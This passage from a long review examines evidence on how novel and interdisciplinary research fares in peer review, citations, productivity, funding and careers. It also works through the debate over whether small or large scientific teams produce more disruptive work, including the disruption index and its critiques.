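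Missing rejections could have exaggerated these figures. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually had to calculate novelty from the published version of a manuscript, so they could include a rejected paper only if they found it in print elsewhere. At *Cell*, they couldn't find 46% of rejected papers, compared with only 5% of accepted ones. If novel papers are harder to publish after a rejection, more of them will be missing, and the acceptance rate for novel work will look too high. For 2,778 *Cell* submissions, they had the original files. The novelty of the submitted and published versions correlated at 0.75, and novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. This makes it less likely that revisions during review explain the result, but the missing papers could still bias it.

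### Why proposals and manuscripts may fare differently

Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which unbiased evaluators reject surprising ideas as proposals but welcome them as results. Suppose a reviewer thinks a surprising idea has a 10% chance of being right and would be worth 5 if it were, while a familiar idea has an 80% chance and would be worth 1 (the figures are invented). The expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the reviewer prefers the familiar proposal. If both studies are then done and the results raise each idea's chance of being right to 90%, the expected values become 4.5 and 0.9, and the reviewer prefers the surprising paper without having changed standards.

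This account fits both studies, but neither tests it directly, and the studies differ in other ways. Novel projects that fail may never become manuscripts, so an editor sees a better selection of them than a grant reviewer does. The grant study measured novelty by counting pairs of index terms that had never appeared together, whereas the journal study looked at whether pairs of journals were rare.

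How novelty is measured may also help explain why Wang and colleagues found novel papers in less prominent journals while Teplitskiy and colleagues found that editors preferred them. When Wang and colleagues included both measures in one analysis, papers with first-time pairs still appeared in journals with lower Impact Factors, but atypical papers did not. Editors may be more comfortable with a rare combination that some readers will recognise than with one nobody has seen before.

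Ke and colleagues review several studies of funding records which suggest that a history of unusual work can also count against an applicant. Veugelers and colleagues (2022) found that applicants to the European Research Council who had published risky research were less likely to win a grant, even if they also had highly cited papers. Ayoubi and colleagues (2021) found that scientists who did novel work received lower ratings in a Swiss programme. In Japan, Wang and colleagues (2018) compared projects funded by competitive grants with projects funded from institutions' regular budgets. The competitively funded projects were more novel on average, but this held only for high-status researchers. Among lower-status researchers, the competitively funded projects were less novel. None of these studies randomised who did novel work, so other differences between applicants may explain part of these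 results.

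## Interdisciplinary work: citations, output and funding

Interdisciplinary research draws on several fields, but usually in combinations that are already common. Readers may therefore take it up more quickly than highly novel research, and it is unclear whether being interdisciplinary reduces a paper's citations.

*Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* (Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D’Este, 2015) opens with a review of earlier studies, whose results conflict. Steele and Stier (2000) found that forestry papers with more diverse sources had more citations. Rinia and colleagues (2001) found no relationship in Dutch physics. Levitt and Thelwall (2008) found that in some natural sciences, articles in journals that belong to more than one field had only about half as many citations as other articles. Larivière and Gingras (2010) found that papers were cited least when they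 cited other fields either very little or very heavily. These researchers were not all measuring the same thing, which may be why they disagree.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Variety is the number of fields a paper cites, balance is how evenly it cites them, and disparity is how far apart they are. Suppose a paper on fisheries has ten references: six to ecology, three to statistics and one to economics. Its variety is 3. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues calculate balance from each field's share of the references, *p*, and the number of fields, *n*:

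balance = −Σ *p* ln(*p*) ÷ ln(*n*)

Balance is 1 when every field has the same share of the references, and close to 0 when one field has nearly all of them. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a balance of 0.90 ÷ 1.10, or 0.82.

Disparity is the average distance between the fields. Analysts estimate distance from citation patterns, treating fields as close if papers often cite them together or if they cite similar work. With invented distances of 0.7 between ecology and statistics, 0.9 between ecology and economics, and 0.5 between statistics and economics, the paper's disparity is 0.7.

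Many studies combine all three properties in one index, Rao-Stirling diversity:

diversity = sum of (share of field A × share of field B × distance between them) over all pairs of different fields

Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the fisheries paper scores 0.39. If it had eight references to ecology and one to each of the other fields, its variety and disparity would stay the same, but its balance would fall to 0.58 and its diversity to 0.27. If it cited zoology instead of economics, only its disparity and diversity would change. Two papers can therefore have similar diversity scores for different reasons.

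### Two studies that disagree about distance

Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, analysed 646,669 Web of Science articles from 2001, the same year that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan used to study first-time journal pairs. They calculated seven common measures of interdisciplinarity for each article, then used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, to reduce them to three scores, for variety, balance and disparity. They compared articles only with others in the same journal, and allowed for international collaboration and the number of authors, pages and references.

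Yegros-Yegros and colleagues studied 62,408 papers from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science, and atomic, molecular and chemical physics. They counted each paper's citations over five years relative to the average for its field, and controlled for the field, the numbers of authors and institutions, and the countries involved. The table shows the difference in citations associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each property. The five-year figures are rough conversions of their coefficients for a paper with an average citation score.

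| | 2001 papers, 3 years | 2005 papers, 5 years | 2001 papers, 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 1.3% fewer | about 17% more | 1.5% more |
| Balance | no clear difference | about 9% fewer | 2.5% fewer |
| Disparity | 2.4% fewer | about 5% fewer | 5.8% more |

When Wang, Thijs and Glänzel put all three scores into one model, only disparity still had a clear relationship with long-term citations. The estimates for variety and balance had the same signs as before but were no longer significant at the 5% level.

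Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also found that citations rose and then fell with each property, in an inverted U. Their coefficients imply that citations peak at a variety of about 18 fields, while the average paper cited eight or nine. The peaks for balance and disparity were at 0.44 and 0.29, well below the averages of 0.81 and 0.58. Most papers in the sample would therefore be expected to gain citations from more variety, less balance and less disparity. The researchers call the best-cited pattern "proximal" interdisciplinarity, in which a paper stays mainly within its own field and borrows a little from several neighbours. The combined diversity index was unrelated to citations in their data, probably because its parts had opposite relationships with them.

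The difference in citation windows is the best available explanation for why the studies disagree about disparity. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel's estimate is negative at three years and positive at 13, for the same papers and method. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found a penalty using a five-year window, which is much closer to three years than to 13. They did not count later citations, so their data cannot show whether the penalty would have disappeared.

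The citation window doesn't explain the conflict over variety, whose estimate was negative at three years but large and positive at five. Differences between the models may explain it. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel adjusted for the length of the reference list, which leaves little for variety to explain because longer lists usually cover more fields. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues left length out of their main model, reasoning that interdisciplinary work may need more references. Their results were largely the same when they allowed for unusually short and long lists.

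Comparing papers within a journal leaves out any effect that interdisciplinarity has on which journal accepts a paper. If papers that join distant fields tend to appear in journals with fewer readers, Wang, Thijs and Glänzel's estimates would exclude this disadvantage, while those of Yegros-Yegros and colleagues would include it. The two studies also score interdisciplinarity differently. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues object that factor analysis produces vague versions of variety, balance and disparity, because it builds them from indices that already mix the three.

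The studies agree most about balance, which is how evenly a paper divides its references between fields. Evenly divided papers have fewer citations in the long run than papers with a clear home field. This fits the finding by Uzzi and colleagues that hit papers tend to combine mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel give two possible reasons. Evenly divided work may fail more often because it requires reconciling several ways of thinking, or readers trained in one discipline may not recognise its value. The same two explanations could apply to disparity, which is how different the cited fields are from each other. In that case, citations rise after the early years, which suggests that readers are slow to recognise the work's value, because failed research would be unlikely to recover.

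### A later peak

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research*, looked for a delay in a much larger sample. They took 16.5 million articles from 1970 to 2007, counted their citations through 2020, and measured how interdisciplinary each article was by its Rao-Stirling diversity across 295 fields. Average yearly citations peaked about three years after publication for the least interdisciplinary third of the articles, five years for the middle third and seven years for the most interdisciplinary third.

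The delay was smaller for individual papers. On average, the least interdisciplinary 5% peaked after 7.1 years and the most interdisciplinary 5% after 8.6 years. Highly interdisciplinary papers took 29% longer to peak than less interdisciplinary ones in biology and 22% longer in physics, but only 7% longer in chemistry and 3% longer in medicine. The delay remained when Zhang and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that researcher's other papers (author fixed effects), so it was not simply a result of less prominent researchers doing more interdisciplinary work.

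These results make the citation window a more plausible explanation for why the studies conflict, though a combined index can't show whether disparity causes the delay. They don't show an overall citation penalty for interdisciplinary work, since the least interdisciplinary papers averaged fewer citations a year over the first ten years. The analysis of individual peaks leaves out the 30% of papers with no citations or no clear peak, so it doesn't show whether interdisciplinary papers are more likely to go uncited.

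### More citations but fewer papers

A researcher might write well-cited interdisciplinary papers and still be worse off if each one takes longer to produce. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) tested this in *Prominent but Less Productive*, using data on 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that work with industry. The figures below come from their July 2015 draft, and *Administrative Science Quarterly* published the final article in 2017. The scientists had written about 32,000 articles by 2005, and Leahey and colleagues counted citations to these up to 2010. They measured how interdisciplinary each article was with a version of Rao-Stirling diversity, then averaged the scores for each scientist.

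An increase of 0.1 in a scientist's average interdisciplinarity score was associated with 7.7% fewer articles over a career and 6.9% more citations per article. A scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity would have about 24 articles and 297 citations, versus 26 and 253 for one at the 20th percentile. The draft also states that publishing fewer articles makes the overall effect on citations negative. This is probably a mistake, because the effect it gives is far larger than its other estimates could produce and conflicts with the citation totals above.

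The same pattern appeared within careers. Scientists published fewer articles in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, and their more interdisciplinary articles were cited more than their others. Lasting differences in ability between scientists can't explain this. Interdisciplinarity still predicted citations after Leahey and colleagues controlled for each article's mixture of conventional and unusual sources, using scores that Uzzi supplied.

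Leahey and colleagues describe interdisciplinary work as high-risk and high-reward, with more hits and more flops. Their evidence is that citations varied more among a scientist's more interdisciplinary articles (a standard deviation of 30.4) than among the same scientist's other articles (24.2). This wider spread doesn't establish that there were more flops. Citation counts can't go below zero, so a group of papers with a higher average will usually have a wider spread.

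Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, looked directly at poorly cited papers and found the opposite. Among about 2.2 million biomedical papers, those that cited more work from outside their main discipline were less likely to be in the bottom quarter by citations. Most of the difference came from papers that cited nothing outside their discipline, which were 18 percentage points more likely to be in the bottom quarter. Some of these papers may simply have had very short reference lists, which Berkes and colleagues did not adjust for.

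The loss of output depended on the distance between fields. When Leahey and colleagues counted only how many fields a scientist had ever cited, scientists who cited more fields published more articles. That result is partly automatic, because anyone who writes more articles has more chances to cite a new field. They also found some evidence that scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields published more, while those who combined distant fields in a single paper published less. The estimate for separate papers was uncertain and may be partly automatic for the same reason.

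The loss of output was small or absent in fields where interdisciplinary work is common, such as the life sciences, and larger in fields where it is less common, such as electrical engineering.

### Why interdisciplinary researchers publish less

Leahey, writing on the LSE Impact Blog, attributes interdisciplinary researchers' lower output mainly to the difficulty of learning new material and working with people from other fields, rather than to peer review. The evidence is limited but suggests this is right.

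Three results support the first part of the explanation. Teams whose members had published together before had a smaller loss of output, as one would expect if collaborators need time to learn each other's methods and vocabulary. In a survey about 68 recent co-authored papers, respondents whose papers were more interdisciplinary reported less clear communication and more difficulty generating ideas, although none of these differences was significant at the 5% level. Leahey also interviewed scholars who had trained formally in a second field after getting tenure in their first. One said that moving between political philosophy and mathematical work was "just a bit of a stretch of the brain".

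To test the role of peer review, Leahey and colleagues looked at 711 articles from two journals and found no relationship between interdisciplinarity and time under review. But all of these articles had been published, so the test couldn't show whether interdisciplinary papers are rejected more often. So they also searched for working papers by the same scientists and checked which had later been published. The 122 published papers were slightly more interdisciplinary than the 115 unpublished ones, the opposite of what reviewer bias against interdisciplinary work would produce. This is useful evidence, but the papers came from only 63 authors, and the two groups total 237, more than the 220 working papers reported in the draft.

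Researchers do complain about reviewers. The 18 scholars whom Leahey describes in *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research* spoke of problems with both evaluation and doing the work. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary research in software engineering, 14 participants gave examples of reviewers who lacked the necessary expertise. Authors in any field may say this of reviewers who reject them, so these accounts don't show that interdisciplinary papers fare worse. The abstract of the 2017 article by Leahey and colleagues leaves both explanations open.

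### Grants

Interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding in the most complete study of the question. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) covers all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014, funded or not. Applicants choose their research fields from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belongs to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages, and the fields' positions in a tree of related subjects, to score each proposal from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even division between very distant fields), so the score reflects both balance and disparity.

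Bromham and colleagues' equation gives a success rate of about 20.5% for a proposal with a score of 0 and 14.7% for one with a score of 1. An applicant would need to submit about seven proposals with a score of 1 to win one grant, compared with five with a score of 0. The relationship appeared in nearly every field, and remained after they allowed for the number of investigators and the type of university. They could not tell whether interdisciplinary proposals were worse on average or reviewers were less able to judge them. Reviewers' dislike of novelty could also contribute, since some interdisciplinary proposals are novel.

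In *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021), Sun, Livan and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They used 44,419 grants awarded by the seven British research councils between 2006 and 2018, and counted researchers as interdisciplinary if at least two councils had funded them. They matched each one with a researcher funded by only one council who was similar in number and size of grants, team size, project length and university.

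In 958 matched pairs, the interdisciplinary researchers reported about as many papers per project as the others, but these papers had fewer citations after five years. In a second comparison, of 709 pairs with similar records from 2006 to 2010, including publications, the interdisciplinary researchers won more grants from 2011 to 2018, and their grants were larger on average. Sun and colleagues suggest that interdisciplinary researchers may be "late bloomers".

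The two studies are compatible. Bromham and colleagues measured the chance that a single proposal succeeds, while Sun and colleagues measured how much funding a person wins and had no data on rejected proposals. Interdisciplinary researchers could have a lower success rate and still win more grants by applying more often, which is easier for someone who can apply to several councils. The British sample is also selective, because everyone classed as interdisciplinary had already persuaded two councils to fund them, so the study doesn't show how a newcomer with broad interests would do.

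### Careers

Berkes and colleagues followed the careers of 154,021 people who earned doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They measured interdisciplinarity as the share of a paper's references outside its main discipline. They grouped people by the papers each researcher wrote around the time of their dissertation, and considered a publishing career over after five years without a paper.

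Half of the researchers who started out in the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by their eighth year. Among those who started out moderately interdisciplinary, between the top tenth and the bottom quarter, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. The least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped earlier than this middle group. The records don't show why people stopped. Some may have failed to find a permanent post, and others may have chosen jobs in industry or medicine where they had no reason to publish.

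Among the people who stayed, those who had started out interdisciplinary became less so, especially in the first few years, while those who had started in one discipline gradually broadened. Berkes and colleagues suggest that the interdisciplinary group may have been responding to the demands of hiring and tenure, which departments control. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) reports a related obstacle. However, Wang, Thijs and Glänzel cite a study by Millar in which graduates with interdisciplinary dissertations had more success finding posts and published more.

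### Reading a broad candidate's publication record

These results suggest that an employer should make only a small allowance for interdisciplinary work. Leahey and colleagues found that moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity lowered a scientist's output by about two papers out of 26. Suppose a specialist has 26 papers and a broad candidate of the same career age has 16. Interdisciplinarity would account for only about a fifth of the ten-paper gap. The employer would need to look for other explanations for the rest, such as different publishing habits in the two fields or time spent outside academia.

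The same is true of citations. In Wang, Thijs and Glänzel's data, a paper one standard deviation above average in disparity had 2.4% fewer citations after three years, or 40 instead of 41. Chance and subject matter cause much larger differences between individual papers, so reading two or three of the papers would be more informative than adjusting the citation count. If the papers are more than ten years old, slow recognition is no longer a good explanation for low citations.

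Employers may also want to check whether a candidate combines fields within papers or works in them separately. A person who has written one paper in statistics, one in ecology and one in economics may know all three fields without having had to reconcile them. Someone who combines all three in every paper has done the harder work of reconciling them, but co-authors may have supplied the expertise in two of the fields, so the employer has to ask what the candidate contributed.

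At the Australian success rates, an interdisciplinary applicant who submitted three proposals would have about a 62% chance of winning nothing, compared with about 50% for an applicant from a single field. An empty grant record is therefore weak evidence against either applicant, and slightly weaker against the interdisciplinary one.

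## Small teams and large teams

Two specialists can combine their fields by working together, so the case for hiring one broad researcher depends partly on how well teams do. Larger teams do well on citations and tail novelty. But Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, found that small teams did better at producing work that displaces older work. Other researchers have disputed this finding, mainly because they doubt the measure of displacement.

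### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to study patents, and Wu and colleagues applied it to papers. To score a paper, an analyst counts three groups of later papers. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its sources, and R is the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the paper.

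disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Suppose 30 later papers cite only the paper, ten cite both it and its sources, and 60 cite only its sources. The score is (30 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.20. A paper scores 1 if every later paper cites it but not its sources, and −1 if every later paper cites both. The reasoning is that researchers stop citing the sources once the new paper has replaced them.

The more papers there are in R, the closer the score is to zero. If one of the sources were famous and R were 360 instead of 60, the score would fall to 0.05, even though the people who cite the paper would treat it the same way as before.

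Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of self-organised criticality, in which a system drifts by itself to the brink of sudden change. Most later papers that cite it don't cite its sources, so it scores 0.86, in the top 1%. The other reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted decades earlier. Later papers that cite it nearly always cite its sources too, so it scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%. That experiment won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize in 2001, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

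On average, though, the scores agreed with expert opinion. Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name papers that had disrupted their fields and papers that had developed existing ideas. The 104 disruptive papers averaged 0.215, and the 86 developing papers averaged −0.011. Papers reporting Nobel Prize-winning work averaged 0.10, which is in the top 2%.

Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can mean a large difference in rank. Review articles averaged −0.0009, at about the 46th percentile, and the original articles they reviewed averaged 0.0008, at about the 77th. A gap of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to 1, separates them by 31 percentile points. Wu and colleagues reported most of their results in percentiles, which makes differences between teams look much larger than they do in the raw scores.

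### The decline with team size

Wu and colleagues started with more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their main analysis covered 24.2 million papers with at least one citation, 2.5 million patents and only 26,900 software projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project as citing another if its programmers had copied the other's code to build on it.

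As teams grew from one member to 50, the average disruption percentile fell by 70 points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by ten authors. But ten-author teams were 50% more likely to produce a paper in the top 5% by citations. The decline in disruption was steeper among highly cited papers and appeared in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, which publish many conference papers that the data left out.

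Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need steady funding and results, which would make risky projects harder to justify.

Wu and colleagues compared each author's papers only with the same author's other papers, to test whether people who work in small teams are simply more original. Disruption still declined with team size. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports the decline on the index's own scale, using about two million papers by 89,000 scholars. Each additional team member was associated with a score 0.00027 lower across all scholars and 0.00018 lower among papers by the same scholar, so about two-thirds of the relationship remained. At the same-scholar rate, the score would fall by about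 0.0016 if a researcher moved from working alone to a team of ten.

Comparing an author's small-team papers with the same author's large-team papers doesn't remove differences between the projects. A physicist might write up an odd idea alone and join a large team for an experiment that the field has planned for years. Adjusting for topic, using titles and abstracts, barely changed the estimate, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment may miss finer differences between projects. They concluded in 2019 that most of the difference appears to result from team size itself, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

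The 2017 version also reports that, among papers funded by major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may favour safe projects, that applicants may propose what they expect reviewers to like, or that a small team may feel bound to its plan once it has funding. If any of these explanations is right, being small is not enough to make a team's work disruptive.

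In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans said funders should act like venture capitalists rather than big banks, and back many small, largely disconnected efforts.

### Longer reference lists

Other researchers can reproduce the basic pattern. *SciSciNet*, an open database for the science of science, shows the same fall in disruption percentile across 48.6 million papers. The dispute is about the cause. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that much of the pattern comes from the way the index treats reference lists. Their argument is easier to follow with the formula rearranged:

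disruption index = [(F − B) ÷ (F + B)] ÷ [1 + R ÷ (F + B)]

In the example above, this is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.20 again. The first part must lie between −1 and 1, but the second has no upper limit. A paper with more references has more sources for other people to cite, so R grows and the score moves towards zero. Reference lists have grown a great deal, with the average article in *Nature* going from seven references in 1970 to 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so large teams would tend to have scores closer to zero even if their size made no difference.

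Petersen and colleagues tested how the length of an article's reference list affects its score, using 18,644 articles that the journal *PNAS* published from 2011 to 2015. Some appeared in PNAS Plus, an online format for longer articles. The journal reviewed both kinds in the same way, and they had similar numbers of authors and citations, but the longer articles averaged 57 references and the others 41. The longer articles' scores were slightly closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference.

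They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the numbers of references and citations and comparing each article with others from the same journal and year. After these adjustments, disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between articles with two authors and those with 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they consider too small to matter for policy. In their results section, disruption rises from three authors upwards, but in the abstract the relationship turns positive only at eight.

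The same objections apply to a better-known claim by Park, Leahey and Funk, who used the index in 2023 to argue that papers and patents had become less disruptive over time. According to Petersen and colleagues, critics then found that many older records were missing their references. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 once anyone cites it, so these gaps made the past look more disruptive than it was. After adjusting for team size and for the numbers of references and citations, Petersen and colleagues found a very small rise in disruption since the mid-2000s.

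### Longer citation windows

Petersen and colleagues counted each paper's citations for five years, whereas the 2019 study used the longest window available. In *Team size and its negative impact on the disruption index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue that this difference explains the disagreement, because papers by small teams take longer to attract attention and a short window would underestimate how disruptive they become. Wu was also the first author of the 2019 study.

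They applied an earlier model by Petersen and colleagues to 1.9 million papers from six different years, counting citations up to 2020. For papers from 2015, which had five years of citations, they reproduced the positive effect of team size. The effect was negative for papers from 2010, which had ten years of citations, and for papers from 2000 and 1995. The more elaborate 2025 model gave a similar reversal between papers from 2015 and papers from 2000.

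These comparisons change the year of publication as well as the window, so the older papers might differ for some other reason. Lin, Li and Wu checked this by scoring the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over a short and a long window, and found nearly the same reversal. They describe the long window as 20 years, but their other data end in 2020, only 15 years after 2005.

The reply does answer one criticism of the 2019 study. Lin, Li and Wu list 13 checks from that study, covering factors such as field, author, journal and self-citation, but none concerns the length of the reference list. The new models adjust for this length and still show a negative effect over long windows. Unlike the 2019 study, they do not compare papers by the same author.

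### 320 versions of one test

The two sides had made so many different choices that it was hard to tell which ones mattered. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran every combination of the main choices on one set of papers. They used five versions of the index, four citation windows and four yes-or-no decisions, which gave 320 models. The yes-or-no decisions were whether to adjust for citations, adjust for references, exclude extreme papers, and compare authors with themselves. To count in B, a later paper must cite at least one of the original paper's sources in the first version of the index, and at least five in the last, since a single shared source may mean little.

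Leibel and Bornmann kept only papers whose references were all in Web of Science, to avoid the problem of missing references. This left 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, of which 81% were in biology or medicine. The table shows the change in disruption, in standard deviations, associated with one more author.

| Models | Change per additional author |
|---|---|
| Choices made by Wu and colleagues | −0.024 |
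| Choices made by Petersen and colleagues | +0.006 |
| Average of all 320 models | −0.0069 |
| Average of the 60 most plausible models | −0.0091 |
| Most negative of those 60 | −0.0154 |

Of the 320 estimates, 222 (69%) were negative and statistically significant, and 38 were positive and significant. Apart from the version of the index, comparing authors with themselves made the largest difference, lowering the estimate by 0.0075 on average. Adjusting for citations raised it by 0.0049. Lengthening the citation window from five years to the maximum raised it by 0.0017, though it should have fallen if Lin, Li and Wu's explanation is right. This is an average over many models, including some poor ones, so it doesn't refute their explanation, but it is reason to doubt that the window alone caused the disagreement.

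Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they considered hard to defend, keeping only those that compared authors with themselves, adjusted for citations and used a window of at least ten years. Of the remaining 60 estimates, 58 (97%) were significantly negative and none was significantly positive. Some of this agreement follows from the selection, since comparing authors with themselves lowers the estimates more than any other choice. But there is a good independent reason for that choice, because creative people may prefer small teams.

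Leibel and Bornmann could not settle whether to adjust for the length of the reference list, so their 60 models include both options. An analyst should adjust if long lists merely distort the index. But researchers with a radically new idea may have little earlier work to cite. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record, which had six references and launched a new line of research. If small teams write more papers of this kind, adjusting would remove part of a real effect.

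The effect was very small in either case. On the average estimate, a paper by seven authors scores about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a paper by two, or roughly 0.0006 on the index's scale. The difference between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was about six times as large, at 30% of a standard deviation. That comparison probably exaggerates the individual's importance, because the sample had only about three papers per author, and averages over three papers vary a lot by chance. Even so, an employer has little reason to worry about team size. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally.

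### A new index

In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the original finding was backwards. They analysed 47 million papers from OpenAlex in two ways.

First, they randomly deleted references from papers by two or more authors until the lists were as short as those in single-author papers. In the original data, disruption fell with team size whether they counted citations for two years or 30. After the deletions, it rose with team size however long they counted citations. If the length of reference lists is the real problem, counting citations for longer doesn't restore small teams' advantage.

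A weakness of this test is that Huang and Xie deleted references only from papers with several authors and left single-author papers' lists intact. When they removed a source, any later paper that cited both that source and the team's paper could move from B to F, which made the team look more disruptive. The missing references in old records inflated scores in the same way, so the deletions could have produced at least part of the rise. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores automatically, and they don't treat the result as a measure of cause and effect.

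Second, they proposed a new index that applies the original formula to one reference at a time and averages the results, so a long reference list no longer adds to R. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it rose in all four broad areas of science they examined.

To test the index, they collected 1,469 recognised breakthroughs from six sources, including Nobel Prizes, the Turing Award in computing and *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. Given a random recognised paper and a random ordinary paper, the new index scores the recognised paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the source. The original index does so 26% to 79% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

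That striking improvement may arise simply because the new index gives higher scores to papers with more citations. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its sources has 100, with 50 later papers citing both. For that source, F is 950, B is 50 and R is 50, so the score is 0.86. Now suppose another paper has 20 citations, and one later paper cites both it and a source with 100 citations. F is 19, B is 1 and R is 99, so the score is 0.15. In both cases, 5% of the later papers that cite the paper also cite the source, so the first scores higher only because it has more citations. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, and papers by larger teams tend to have more than those by smaller teams. Huang and Xie show that the number of references can't explain how well their index identifies breakthroughs, but this doesn't rule out the number of citations as an explanation.

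The analysis also leaves out uncited papers, which made up 39% of single-author papers in the database, compared with 14.5% of papers by ten or more authors.

Whether disruption rises or falls with team size therefore depends on how researchers measure it. Leibel and Bornmann's estimates of the relationship are close to zero. Theirs are the most informative estimates because they used papers with complete references and compared papers by the same author.

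### Who is on the team

Teams of the same size can differ greatly in who belongs to them. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, measured whether a team's members came from separate circles of collaborators. For each paper, they linked the authors who had published together before, counted the separate groups that resulted, and divided by the number of authors:

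structural diversity = number of separate groups ÷ number of authors

Six authors who have all worked together before form one group, so their score is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17. If the six are three pairs of past collaborators, with no earlier work between pairs, they score 0.5. Six authors who have never worked together score 1.

Peng and colleagues calculated the structural diversity of the teams behind 260 million papers in OpenAlex. Among teams of the same size, those with more separate groups wrote more disruptive papers. After adjusting for team size, authors' experience, field and year, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in structural diversity was associated with a 0.025 increase in a field-adjusted disruption score.

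Structural diversity also mattered more in larger teams. Among teams with average structural diversity, disruption fell as team size grew. The coefficients imply that this decline would disappear when diversity was about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and that beyond that point larger teams would be more disruptive than smaller ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that large teams are conservative when their members are too alike, rather than because of their size.

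In a comparison of matched computer science papers, those in the top quarter for structural diversity had an average disruption score of 0.06, compared with −0.06 for those in the bottom quarter. Differences in structural diversity near the middle of the range had almost no effect on disruption.

The relationship is much weaker than one of their figures suggests. They report that structural diversity explains 62% of the variation in disruption, but that figure is for averages over large groups of papers, which hide most of the differences between individual papers. For individual papers, the full model explains only 1.4% of the variation, even with all its other factors included. The model also does not adjust for the number of references, so the main objection to the 2019 study applies here too.

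Repeated collaboration might produce the same pattern even when the team has new ideas. People who have worked together for years often continue a line of research and cite their earlier joint papers, which a team of strangers doesn't have. Anyone who follows that line will cite both the new paper and the old ones, which lowers the disruption score.

Structural diversity also measures who has worked with whom, not what anyone knows. Six machine-learning researchers who have never worked together would score 1, while an ecologist, an economist and a statistician who have written together for years would score 0.33. Peng and colleagues treat separate groups of collaborators as a sign of different knowledge, and they report that teams with higher scores combined more fields. That inference is reasonable on average over millions of papers but unreliable for any one team.

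### Why team size says little about breadth

None of these studies of team size measured whether team members had broad or narrow knowledge. The evidence that larger teams have more tail novelty has the same gap. If small teams are slightly more disruptive, that could be because people with broad knowledge need fewer collaborators, or because a specialist working alone has nobody to talk them out of a strange idea.

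In the 2017 version of their study, Wu and colleagues found that unusual combinations of journals became more common as teams grew to between eight and ten members, then became less common than in single-author papers. They suggest that two distant ideas are more likely to reach print together when a few people have experience of both than when the experience is scattered across many. This interpretation favours breadth in individuals and is plausible, but they inferred it from the number of authors without looking at anyone's experience.

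The number of authors on a paper also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the group that employs them. Someone in a department of 30 may write most of their papers with one colleague, and someone in a group of four may join projects elsewhere that have 50 authors.

An employer with one post to fill will turn a team of six into a team of seven whether they hire a specialist or a generalist. Any effect of team size is therefore no reason to prefer either candidate.

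A candidate's effect on structural diversity depends on whom they have published with, not on their breadth. Suppose the six existing members form two groups of three that have never published with each other, which gives a score of 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. A specialist who had published with neither group would raise the score to 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. A generalist who had published with people in both would join them into one group and lower the score to 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14, even though that person might be best able to help the groups understand each other.

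## Whether unusual combinations overturn earlier ideas

Papers that cite unusual sources may attract citations without replacing earlier ideas. Li and colleagues compared atypicality with the disruption index and found that when one is higher, the other tends to be lower. They conclude that recombination mostly carries a dominant idea into new topics, while breakthroughs usually replace a dominant idea within its own topic.

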